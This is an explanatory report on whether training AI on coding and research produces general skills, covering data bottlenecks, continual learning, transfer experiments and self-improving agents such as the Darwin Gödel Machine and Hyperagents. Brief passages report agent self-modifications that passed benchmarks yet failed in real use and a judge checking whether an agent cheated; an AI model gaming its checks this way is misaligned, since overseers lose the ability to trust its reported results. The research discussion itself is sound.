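*E* is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. When a developer has balanced size and data well, the last two terms are about equal. An infinitely large model would remove the term with *N*, so the term with *D* could roughly double without making the total worse. Since β is about 0.28, doubling that term means using about 2^(1/0.28), or 12, times less data. Patel's figure is about ten, and both are far smaller than a million. The formula describes current training methods, so a different method could do much better. Patel says the companies plan to have automated researchers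 find one.

Reed's third step is that even this wouldn't help, because a better learner still can't learn without data. The most careful reply is *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought agrees that a company which had trained its AI for research would lack data on most other jobs. It also agrees that trained networks carry over poorly, so a network produced by a burst of self-improvement could not immediately replace every kind of worker. But it distinguishes the trained network from the method that trained it. AlphaZero's learning method worked for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is useless at Go. Researchers developed the Transformer, the network design behind language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. Humans evolved their ability to learn as hunters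 on the savanna, and people now use it to learn string theory.

If an automated researcher found a method that learns as efficiently as a person, companies could collect the missing data quickly. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job who record their screens and wear cameras for four months. That gives

1,000 × 4 months = 4,000 months ≈ 333 years of experience.

Experience totalling 333 years is several careers' worth for a learner that learns like a person, but far too little for one that needs a million times as much. Better sample efficiency therefore doesn't remove the need for data about the work, but it could reduce the amount enough that a rich company could organise its collection, which would otherwise be impossible.

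The calculation makes the plan look a little better than it is, because a thousand four-month periods differ from one long career. Nobody in the sample would follow a lawsuit from the first filing to a verdict three years later. The recordings would also show what people did but often not why. Reed told Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera, narrated the job and answered the AI's questions, the first round of training probably wouldn't work, and that such delays would add up to years. In the same article, Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for leading AI developers, says there are only so many top experts to hire, and that people who try to go too fast will "just produce slop".

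Companies may also refuse to share their data, which for many is their main advantage over competitors. AI firms now win corporate customers by promising not to train on it. Forethought expects some companies to sell their data if the price is high enough and others to agree to exclusive deals, under which the AI trained on a firm's data works only for that firm. Once one company in an industry had made a deal, its competitors would find it hard to keep refusing. Exclusive deals would spread AI into many kinds of work, but the skills would be split among thousands of separate versions, none of which would be a general model that can do everything.

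The weakest part of Forethought's reply is its choice of examples. Chess and Go have fixed rules, clear winners and unlimited free practice, conditions that Patel says are missing elsewhere. The Transformer did carry over to images, but there were billions of images to train it on. Human learning is the best example because it does work for politics and business. However, Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* questions whether sample efficiency is a single ability. Learning to drive in a few dozen hours, seeing the trick in a mathematical problem and learning a new job may draw on different abilities. An automated researcher that improved its learning methods on mathematics and code could end up with a model that sees mathematical tricks very quickly but is still slow to learn a new job.

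AI research might push developers towards general learning anyway. Forethought points out that today's models understand the Transformer partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI systems invent something equally important, that human writing won't exist, and a model that needs it may fall behind people at using its own inventions. A company that wants self-improvement to continue would then have to make its models learn from much less material, and that ability might be useful well outside AI research.

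### Learning on the job

A model may not need data about a job in advance if it can learn while doing the job. People learn this way, and employers often estimate that a new employee takes six months or more to become productive. Patel considers two ways for a model to do the same. In the first, the model's context holds everything that happens on the job, so a long enough context could cover the whole six months. In the second, called continual learning, the developer keeps updating the model's parameters with what the model has learned.

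Keeping everything in context takes a huge amount of memory. Patel calculates that in Meta's Llama 3 70B, each token of context takes up 320 kilobytes, about 35 million times the roughly 0.075 bits that each token of training text leaves in the parameters. A model can learn quickly from its context because it stores so much detail there, but it would be hard to store years of work that way.

Models can also write notes for their later selves, as many agents do now. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, compares this to a row of students who have never played the saxophone. The first tries, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next. No student will play well on the first try, however good the notes become. The comparison is persuasive for skills like playing an instrument, but less so for much office work, where a good handover document can save a new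 employee months.

Patel describes a technique called on-policy self-distillation for moving lessons from context into parameters. The model first spends, say, a week on a real project and builds up a detailed context. This version becomes the teacher. The ordinary model, without that context, then tries the same work and learns from the teacher's probabilities, much as NVIDIA's main model learned from its specialists. The technique doesn't need an automatic score, so it could work for a legal case as well as for code. But the teacher has to have drawn the right lesson. If it attributes winning over a client to a clever argument when the client was just in a hurry, the ordinary model will learn that mistake too.

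Patel's more speculative idea is "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its workplace and practises there. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, could probably beat a human novice after both had spent two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game, because it played dozens of imagined games for each step of the real one. Patel admits that the world is much harder to simulate than a game. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed go further on Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They describe the "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world from experience.

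Some people at AI companies expect continual learning to be an easier problem than it looks. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company had some evidence of this. It also reports a prediction by Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas that someone would solve continual learning satisfactorily in 2026. In August 2026, Patel was still writing about it as a future development.

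Even if learning on the job works, a model would still need practice beforehand, because an employer has to be willing to take it on as a beginner. A marketing firm could tolerate some bad drafts in a model's first week, but a hospital could not tolerate bad operations. AlphaZero learned chess in about four hours, but Transformer cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's observation that self-driving cars have taken decades, because safety limits how quickly they can try things and learn from the results. Patel himself considers training on checkable tasks important because it makes an agent competent enough to start getting experience.

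That helps a developer with a narrow training plan, because the earlier practice could be in general problem-solving rather than in each occupation. But the model would still have to learn each job by doing it. Greenblatt's example involves deployment, since his engineer learns at TSMC, with its machines and staff. Greenblatt and Reed mainly disagree about how long each job would take to learn. On either view, an automated researcher used only inside its developer's data centre would know how to learn law but would not have learned much of it.

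### Checking work that nobody can score

Suppose a model, GPT-8, is building a successor, GPT-9, that should be good at running a business. GPT-8 can measure GPT-9's coding in minutes, but it can't have GPT-9 run a thousand companies for five years and compare the profits. Patel put this problem to Greenblatt as the part of the story he doubted most. Reed also raises it when he asks how a model could tell from a test alone whether its successor had become better at winning the US presidency.

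Greenblatt suggested two checks to Patel. The developer can leave some kinds of task out of training and see whether the model improves at them anyway. The developer can also give the model odd jobs in the real world that take a few days. If the model does well at these, it may also do well at similar jobs that last for months. Forethought has a more detailed version. Researchers develop a learning method on code and mathematics, then see how quickly the resulting model learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. They keep changing the method until it works on tasks very different from those they started with, and add a few real jobs as a final check.

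To choose between two learning methods, an automated researcher only needs to know which is better, not exactly how well each would run a business. Suppose method A scores 70 on the unfamiliar tasks and method B scores 60. If A also produces the better manager, the researcher can pick correctly from these scores without measuring management. This is a much weaker requirement than Reed's argument suggests, and the rankings seem likely to agree often, at least when the differences are large.

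If a researcher tries thousands of methods and keeps the one with the highest score, that method may just happen to suit those tests. The risk grows as the researcher tries more methods, and automated researchers should be especially good at searching quickly and without tiring. The researcher could save some tests for the end, but once it has used them to reject a few candidates, they are no longer an independent check. It would need a steady supply of new tasks, and Reed thinks only customers can provide one.

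It is also unclear how well a model's performance over a few days predicts its performance over several years. Patel sees a warning in Amodei's remark that models may get worse when they work with a longer context than they saw in training. If skill at short tasks doesn't fully carry over to longer versions of the same kind of task, doing well in an office for a week is weak evidence that a model would do well in business for a decade. Amodei was talking about a technical detail, though, and Patel admits he may be reading too much into it.

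People can help evaluate work that automatic scores can't. An experienced lawyer can often tell which of two briefs is better before the judge rules, and NVIDIA already used human evaluators for office assignments. Human evaluation works well for documents but badly for long-range decisions, since experienced investors regularly disagree about which of two business plans is better and many of them turn out to be wrong. An AI company is also less isolated than the system in Reed's argument, because it has customers in many professions. Their complaints and corrections are evidence about real work if they allow the company to use them. Reed's argument therefore applies most strongly to a company that doesn't let customers use its best model.

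### Generality across many models

Eric Drexler, a researcher, thinks the dispute over whether one model can learn everything rests on the wrong picture of how AI improves. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, published in his newsletter AI Prospects, he describes a large collection of specialised tools, each of which makes some part of AI research easier, including building better tools. He rejects the older idea of a single machine that rewrites itself.

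One of Drexler's examples is automatic differentiation. Training a network requires calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Researchers once worked out the formulas by hand for every new type of model, which was slow and led to mistakes. Software such as Theano automated this work, which let many more people try new designs. Other tools now search for good training settings or write fast GPU kernels. None of these tools is general, but they still speed up the research that produces the next ones. For now, people do much of the work of choosing and combining tools, but AI can take that over too. Drexler concludes that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool", because the whole system can be general even if its parts are not.

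A developer can make up for one model's narrow training by using a second model. In the invented example from earlier, a model trained only on AI research scored 80 at research and 55 at law. Suppose its developer also has a legal model that scores 75 at law, and sends each question to the right model. The system then scores 80 and 75, although the research model is no better at law. The developer could still have used the second model's money and computing power for something else, so what it gives up now depends on the company's whole budget and not on what one model learned.

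Drexler's view doesn't answer Reed, because a legal model needs legal data whether it stands alone or is part of a larger system. But it does make the automated researcher's job easier in one way. The researcher could broaden the system by building a separate specialist for each new field, with no risk that training on medicine would damage its skill at coding. AI systems would only need to produce what Drexler calls focused tools on demand, and the data for each field could arrive at a different time.

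Some work is hard to divide in this way. A lawyer in a dispute over a chip patent has to understand the chip, the judge and the client at once, because the judge may not follow a good point about the chip. Someone or something also has to notice which specialist is needed. If a manager asks for help with a supplier who keeps delivering late, the coordinating model has to recognize that the contract might matter before passing the question to a legal model. Drexler gives this role to language models, which understand requests and can use many tools. The coordinator therefore needs some knowledge of nearly everything, so a developer building the system out of specialists would still have to train at least one broad model.

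## Experiments that train models on coding and research tasks

Researchers have also measured transfer directly by training a model on coding or machine-learning research, the work a self-improving system would do, and then testing it on tasks outside that training. Nearly all of these tests use computing tasks, so they show how far skills transfer within AI development, but conclusions about fields such as law or medicine require extrapolation.

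### From one kind of coding to another

The most encouraging result comes from Surge AI, a company that supplies training data. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, took Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning on only 1,700 tasks. In 1,000 of them the model had to make a requested change to a real code repository. In the other 700 it worked through typed commands to produce some result in a computer environment. Experts wrote the tasks along with hidden tests, and the reward was

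reward = requested checks passed / all requested checks, or 0 if the change broke something that used to work.

A solution that passed 9 of 12 checks received a reward of 0.75, and one that passed all 12 but broke an existing feature received 0. Partial credit matters because the model learns from differences in reward between eight attempts at the same task. If the model fully solves a task one time in ten, all eight attempts would fail under a pass-or-fail reward with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the model would learn nothing from them.

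After one pass through the tasks, the model's score rose on all six outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing issues in existing software | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | Adding original features | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Longer and harder command-line tasks | 1.4 | 12.1 |
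| Terminal-Bench 4 | A corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | Building complete systems | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Four of these benchmarks came out after Surge had collected its training tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon, the model also worked in a harness (the software that gives a model its tools) that it had never used in training. SWE-Marathon's projects could take an expert up to 400 hours, and no training task was close to that long. The gain on SWE-Marathon was only four more tasks out of 20, though, and Mehta and colleagues ran the trained model once on each benchmark. The results as a whole are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the gains on SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-Marathon are not statistically significant by themselves.

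The researchers compared the model's attempts at the same tasks before and after training. The original model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses, with the median failed attempt passing 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it built almost everything correctly but put two functions in the wrong place, so 16 of 137 tests failed. The trained model put them where the instructions asked. In another task, the trained model had to write a decompression program without an existing one to compare it with. Although it had never practised on compression programs, it wrote a compressor first, then checked that compressing and decompressing a file gave back the original.

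Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" and already had most of the necessary knowledge. They chose their examples from tasks that only the trained model solved, so the examples don't show how often these habits help. But the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that research training might help with legal tasks when the model already knows nearly all the relevant law. Such a model would probably draft a better contract if it checked its work against every requirement, but checking wouldn't supply law it didn't know.

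Another Surge experiment gives some support to the idea that such habits transfer between fields. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes a model trained on long office assignments that included no software engineering. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The researchers attribute the gain to better habits in setting goals, keeping track of the state of the work and verifying results, which helped the model use what it had learned in pretraining. However, this transfer was from office work to coding, and a company that trained only on AI research would need transfer in the opposite direction.

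Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues at JetBrains (2026) got much less encouraging results in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. They studied seven public models that other groups had tuned to fix software issues like those in SWE-bench. The tuning had raised the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset, by 13 to 33 points. The researchers then tested the models on three tasks based on Django, a web framework that accounts for 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and on LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems. If the models had become better programmers in general, they should at least have improved on the Django tasks.

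In 28 comparisons with the original models, there were 18 declines and 10 improvements:

| Test | Models that improved | Models that declined |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a missing Django method | 6 | 1 |
| Finishing a half-written Django method | 1 | 6 |
| Repairing a broken Django method | 1 | 6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 | 5 |

The declines are less serious than they look. Seven of the 18 came from two of the seven models, which sometimes failed to follow the instructions. The other five models had 11 declines and nine improvements. Many of the changes are also small. A difference of 2.5 points on a Django test is nine tasks out of 359, and each model had one attempt at each task. For most of the models, the tuning therefore seems to have made little difference to other coding work, although repair scores fell by 5 points or more in several cases. Even so, a model can gain 30 points on SWE-bench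 and barely improve on other tasks in the same codebase.

The JetBrains team saw the same pattern when it trained models itself. It fine-tuned two models on each of the three Django tasks separately. Every fine-tuned model improved at the task it was trained on, but scores on the other tests fell in 13 cases and rose in only five. In the most extreme case for the larger model, training on finishing methods raised its score on that task from 60.2 to 74.7 but lowered its repair score from 47.4 to 24.5.

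### Why some coding practice spreads

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *HYBRID-GYM* that the choice of training tasks makes a large difference. They divided coding work into parts and found that about 70% of an agent's actions went into reasoning, exploring the repository and writing the solution. They designed four exercises to practise those parts. The agent had to find a function from a description, find the code responsible for a reported issue, find everything a given function calls, or rewrite a function whose body the researchers had deleted. Stronger models, mostly Claude, solved these exercises, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models to imitate about 4,400 of the successful attempts.

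The next table compares the 32-billion-parameter version with the same model trained on SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym or SWE-smith, three earlier datasets of issue-fixing tasks. All scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Training data | Fixing issues | Writing tests | Building libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| SWE-Gym | 20.6 | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| SWE-smith | 40.2 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
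| Hybrid-Gym | 32.4 | 16.9 | 13.5 |

The model trained on Hybrid-Gym had practised none of these jobs and improved at all of them. Training on SWE-Gym or R2E-Gym made the model much worse at writing tests than it was before, so narrow training can weaken other programming skills. The comparison with SWE-smith is a small example of how training on one set of tasks can mean forgoing gains on another. The two datasets are similar in size, at about 5,000 and 4,500 attempts. The model trained on SWE-smith was 7.8 points better at fixing issues, while the one trained on Hybrid-Gym's more varied exercises was 6.3 points better at writing tests. The datasets also differ in other ways, including the number of repositories they cover, so task variety may not explain the whole difference.

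Xie and colleagues also changed one feature of the training at a time and measured the effect on 50 of the easier SWE-bench problems:

- The practice had to end in the same kind of output as the real job. When the agent described its plan in a message instead of writing it into the code, most of the benefit disappeared.
- It had to involve exploring a repository. Self-contained programming problems did not help much, even when the researchers placed them inside a dummy repository.
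- It had to require some thought. Finding a function taught the model more than renaming one did, and long examples taught it more than short ones.
- It helped to draw the examples from many repositories. One example from each of 500 repositories worked better than 500 examples from seven, and practising on the very repositories in the test gave no extra benefit.

The last of these is encouraging for transfer because it suggests that the model was learning to navigate any codebase. The importance of the output format is less encouraging, because an agent that has practised submitting code changes may need more practice before it can deliver a legal brief, even if the reasoning is similar. These models also started out very weak. The smaller one solved only 1.8% of SWE-bench problems and often got stuck repeating the same action, so part of what it learned was how to use its tools.

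The Kimi model improved on everything and the JetBrains models didn't. One possible reason is the training method. Mehta and colleagues used reinforcement learning, while most of the models that Shibaev and colleagues tested had learned by imitating examples. Imitation can teach a model accidental features of the examples along with the skill. Xie and colleagues saw this when they used OpenAI's o3-mini as a teacher. o3-mini often put its reasoning and its actions in separate turns, and the student learned to produce reasoning without using its tools. When the researchers joined the turns, the same examples became useful. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts, so it is less likely to change unrelated habits. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reinforcement learning carried over to new tasks better than imitation did.

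One of the seven models in the JetBrains tests, DeepSWE-Preview, was trained with reinforcement learning alone. It was the only one with more improvements than declines, but apart from a 4.5-point gain at repair, its scores changed by less than a point. It also started from a newer and stronger model than the others, so the training method may not explain its better results. Hybrid-Gym found good transfer from imitation, so reinforcement learning is not necessary for good transfer.

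The strength of the starting model probably matters too. Kimi K2.7 Code could already solve 60% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro before its extra training. Most of the models behind the JetBrains results started at 7% or less on SWE-bench Verified, which is an easier test. A model that nearly succeeds at many kinds of task can gain a lot from learning to finish them, while a weak model has more to learn about each task separately.

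The tests also differ in whether the model could use tools. All six Kimi benchmarks let the model act as an agent, with tools and many steps, as it had in training. The JetBrains tests required an answer without tools. The model trained on SWE-smith appears in both of the other studies, and its results depend on how the researchers tested it. It improved at writing tests and building libraries when it had tools, but lost 5 points at finishing methods and 7 at repairing them when it didn't.

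None of these experiments varies the training method, the tasks and the starting model separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes. The Kimi experiment is the closest to what a leading developer would do, which is to train a strong model with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, mainly to make it work as an agent. It makes broad gains within computer work likely, but Mehta and colleagues did not test the model on anything else.

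### Models trained to do research

Programming is only part of AI research, and two recent projects train models on more of the job. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to create practice tasks. GPT-5 suggested 1,000 research topics, looked for a suitable public dataset for each, and wrote starter code and a scoring program. It then tried to run each task and repaired or rewrote the code when it failed. This produced 555 working tasks without human help. GPT-5 attempted each task up to 256 times, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on about 17,000 of its better attempts.

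The trained models did better on three sets of machine-learning tasks that they had not practised. On MLGym, where agents try to improve on an existing solution, the combined score rose by 5.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 9.1% for the 8-billion model and 5.9% for the 14-billion model. On MLAgentBench, the largest model's normalised score rose from 0.126 to 0.420, though the score after training varied a lot between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.193. In the third test, the models had to find better settings for training a small language model, and they beat the comparison models by about 5%.

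Cai and colleagues checked the practice tasks against the MLGym and MLAgentBench tasks and found that only six of the 555 were even moderately similar to one of them. The original models often failed because they repeated the same useless edit until they ran out of time, while the trained models usually broke out of such loops and tried something else. Breaking out of loops would help with almost any long task, but every test was in machine learning. The experiment shows that an AI system can produce hundreds of usable research exercises by itself, at least in a field where a program can do the scoring. Because the trained models learned from a much stronger model, whether a model could improve itself this way remains untested here.

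Scoring is harder in the second project. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Faraday to reproduce results from published papers. They removed one results figure from a paper and gave the model an hour and a small share of one AI chip to run an experiment that would recreate it. The original experiment was often far too big for these limits, so the model had to design a smaller but faithful version. Faraday is based on Qwen3.6-27B and can hand programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it practises making decisions about an experiment more than coding.

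A test suite can't measure whether a scaled-down experiment is good, so Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a scoring guide for each task. A judge based on GPT-5.5 then examined the code, the figure and the record of the work. It checked, among other things, whether the experiment tested the paper's claim and whether the agent had cheated. The researchers averaged three judgements to make the reward less noisy, and had the judge estimate which steps deserved credit.

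Faraday trained on 242 figures from machine-learning papers. It beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 73% of the time on those tasks, but it had practised them, so a better test is a set of 68 figures from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as chemistry and materials science. Faraday beat both models on 60% of these, and its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Before training, the same Qwen model with the same access to Codex was the weakest of all the agents, so the improvement can't come from Codex alone. Rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times did not close the gap.

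The paper in one of the materials science tasks reported how a model's accuracy depended on the amount of training data. Faraday repeated the experiment five times at each data size and reported the spread, while GPT-5.5 ran it once in its best attempt. This good experimental practice seems to have carried over from machine learning. But the new papers also describe computer experiments with trained models, so the tasks are closer to machine learning than the word "chemistry" suggests.

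The main uncertainty is how reliable the automatic judge is. Falck and colleagues asked people with doctoral training to rank some of the same attempts, on tasks where two versions of the judge disagreed most. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement between the judge and the experts was 0.19. Agreement between two experts was only 0.30, so people found these cases hard too. In a separate comparison, experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but the researchers had picked cases in which the judge strongly favoured Faraday. The experiment still matters to the dispute about checking, because the training was useful even though no program can mark the work as right or wrong. A developer that trusted the judge could try the same method on legal memos.

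In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents, like human researchers, get better by moving from project to project, with no change to the agents' parameters. Five agents worked through series of three to five related machine-learning tasks, usually with 30 minutes per task. One copy of each agent kept its files and conversation from earlier tasks, and another started each task without them.

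To measure early progress, the researchers averaged the best score an agent had reached so far over the whole 30 minutes. An agent that reaches 80 points after 6 minutes and never improves gets 80 × 24/30, or 64. One that reaches the same 80 points after 15 minutes gets 40. The table gives the advantage, in points, of the copy that kept its experience:

| Agent | Early progress | Final result |
|---|---|---|
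| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents made faster progress with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up clearly better. The average lead from experience fell from 24 points a quarter of the way through to 1.2 points at the deadline. Experience mostly helped the agents produce a first working solution sooner, or a better first solution. It did not make them better at improving their solutions after that.

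Qin and colleagues also let agents pass on written notes about what they had learned. Relevant notes improved the first attempt for three of the four agents compared, but did not reliably lead to better final results than notes from an unrelated series of tasks. Some notes did harm, including one set so specific that it led Sonnet to stick with a weaker type of model. These results fit Patel's doubt about handing notes from one saxophone student to the next. However, a series of five half-hour tasks is very short compared with a research career, and most of the comparisons are based on a single pair of runs.

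### Agents that rewrite their own code

In all these experiments, people decided how to train the model. A self-improving system would have to make such decisions itself, and the best-known small-scale attempt at one is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files, and repeats this loop:

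1. Choose an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. Have a language model study the agent's record on coding tests and propose a new feature.
3. Let the agent add that feature to its own code.
4. Test the new version on coding problems, and put it in the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench problems in the test, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agent learned to view and replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

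The system changed only the program around the language model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, so it could neither damage the model's knowledge nor make the model itself more capable. The improvements carried over to some extent. With a newer Claude model, the starting agent solved 19% of problems and the improved agent solved 59.5%. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot. The agent developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

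The design depends on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. The assumption is reasonable here because changing the agent means editing a Python program. The researchers tested it by running a version in which the original agent did all the editing. That version improved at first and then levelled off, so having better coders do the editing helped.

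But an agent's own score does not perfectly predict how well its descendants will do. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a rule of keeping only improvements would have discarded them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine called the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. Scores can also mislead more seriously. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, says that in two years of building such systems it has seen self-modifications that passed benchmarks and then failed in real use.

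The assumption is much less plausible outside coding. There is no reason to expect an agent that gets better at writing poems to get better at editing its own program. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a version of the machine that doesn't rely on this assumption. Each agent has one part that does the task and another that can edit both parts. The original machine could not change its procedure for proposing improvements, which people had written.

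The researchers tried both systems on two jobs. One was predicting whether a conference had accepted or rejected a machine-learning paper. The other was writing the reward function that teaches a simulated four-legged robot to move. The agents practised on walking, and the final test asked for a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The scores below are medians over five runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect for the paper task:

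| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The original machine, which had more than doubled its coding scores, typically made no progress on the new tasks. It did much better after people rewrote its improvement procedure for them. The hyperagents did at least as well as this adapted version without such help, although their lead could be due to chance. On Polyglot, they improved about as much as the original machine.

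The scores of zero for paper decisions make the progress look larger than it was. Guessing would be right about half the time, but the starting agent scored zero because it failed to give its answers in the required format. Much of the rise to 0.71 therefore came from learning to use that format. The robot task is more convincing evidence of progress, because the hyperagents nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted version often found rewards that only made it stand tall.

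Zhang and colleagues then moved agents that had developed on these two jobs to a new one, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They froze the editing part and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader. Transferring both parts raised the score from 0 to 0.63. Transferring only the editing part produced a gain of 0.62, while transferring only the part that did the task produced a gain of 0.10. A fresh agent typically gained nothing. The skill that carried over was therefore improving an agent. For instance, the editing part had added a record of which changes had worked and a memory for its conclusions, both useful in any field.

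This is the most direct evidence so far that an AI system can learn to improve itself in one area and use that skill in another. The earlier experience mainly helped agents improve faster. After 200 rounds in which the editing part could keep changing, agents with that experience reached 0.64 and fresh ones reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The underlying language models stayed fixed here too, so the experiment doesn't show whether a system could do the same by retraining a model. People also supplied what the agents needed to learn each job, including real conference decisions for the papers and expert grades for the mathematics.

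## Experiments on whether narrow training damages other skills

Training a model only on AI research could make it worse at law or medicine. The coding and research experiments could not have detected this, because nearly all their tests were computing tasks. Other researchers have looked for such damage, usually by training a model on mathematics and then testing it on unrelated work. Mathematics is a reasonable stand-in for AI research because both offer many tasks whose results can be checked.

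### How a model forgets

A neural network doesn't keep each skill in its own set of parameters. Many skills depend on the same ones, so a change that helps with one task can hurt another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a single training step with a formula that amounts to

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the error on the new task.

The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the step goes the opposite way. The formula does not include the error on older tasks.

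A hypothetical model has two parameters, *w* and *v*. Its error at law is (*w* − 1)², and its error at coding is (*w* + *v* − 3)². It starts with *w* = 1 and *v* = 0, so its law error is 0 and its coding error is 4. The two parameters affect the coding error equally, so training on coding raises both by the same amount and stops at *w* = 2 and *v* = 1. The coding error is now 0, but the law error has risen to 1. Raising only *v*, to 2, would have brought both errors to 0, but the coding task did not reward leaving *w* unchanged.

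The natural way to preserve general skills during narrow training is to minimise error on the new task and on general data together. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) treats this as the ideal, but notes that people who adapt a model often can't get its original training data, and that the two aims can conflict.

Researchers disagree about whether forgetting destroys a skill. According to the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, the old knowledge is gone and only retraining can bring it back. An earlier study, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), found in controlled settings that fine-tuning barely changed a model's underlying capabilities. When a skill seemed to disappear, a little of the original training data quickly restored it. A low score after narrow training may therefore mean the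 model has stopped using a skill it still has.

### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

How much a model forgets depends heavily on how it learns. Imitation can teach a model the writer's habits along with the skill. Reinforcement learning strengthens things the model already sometimes does, so it usually changes the model less.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters that had been through pretraining but not the later stages. One copy imitated worked solutions from a larger model, after the researchers had removed those with wrong answers. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for a correct final answer. The table shows most of the scores:

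| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following precise instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting made-up facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

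Both copies became much better at mathematics. The imitating copy got worse on six of the eight tests outside mathematics, while the other copy improved on all eight.

Some of the damage is probably to how the model answers. A model that guessed whether a statement was made up would be right about half the time, so a score of 2.3 suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Huan and colleagues also asked for a resignation email and counted the tokens that each trained copy ranked differently from the original model. The imitating copy ranked 158 differently, including many cases of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which it had learned to use when solving math problems. The other copy ranked only 14 differently.

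The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the step size for imitation was 50 times as large and the reinforcement learning lasted only 140 steps. But Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 other models, most of them released by other groups. For each model, they divided the relative change on other tests by the relative change in mathematics. On tests that need little reasoning, this ratio was negative for all nine models trained by imitation and positive for five of the six trained with reinforcement learning.

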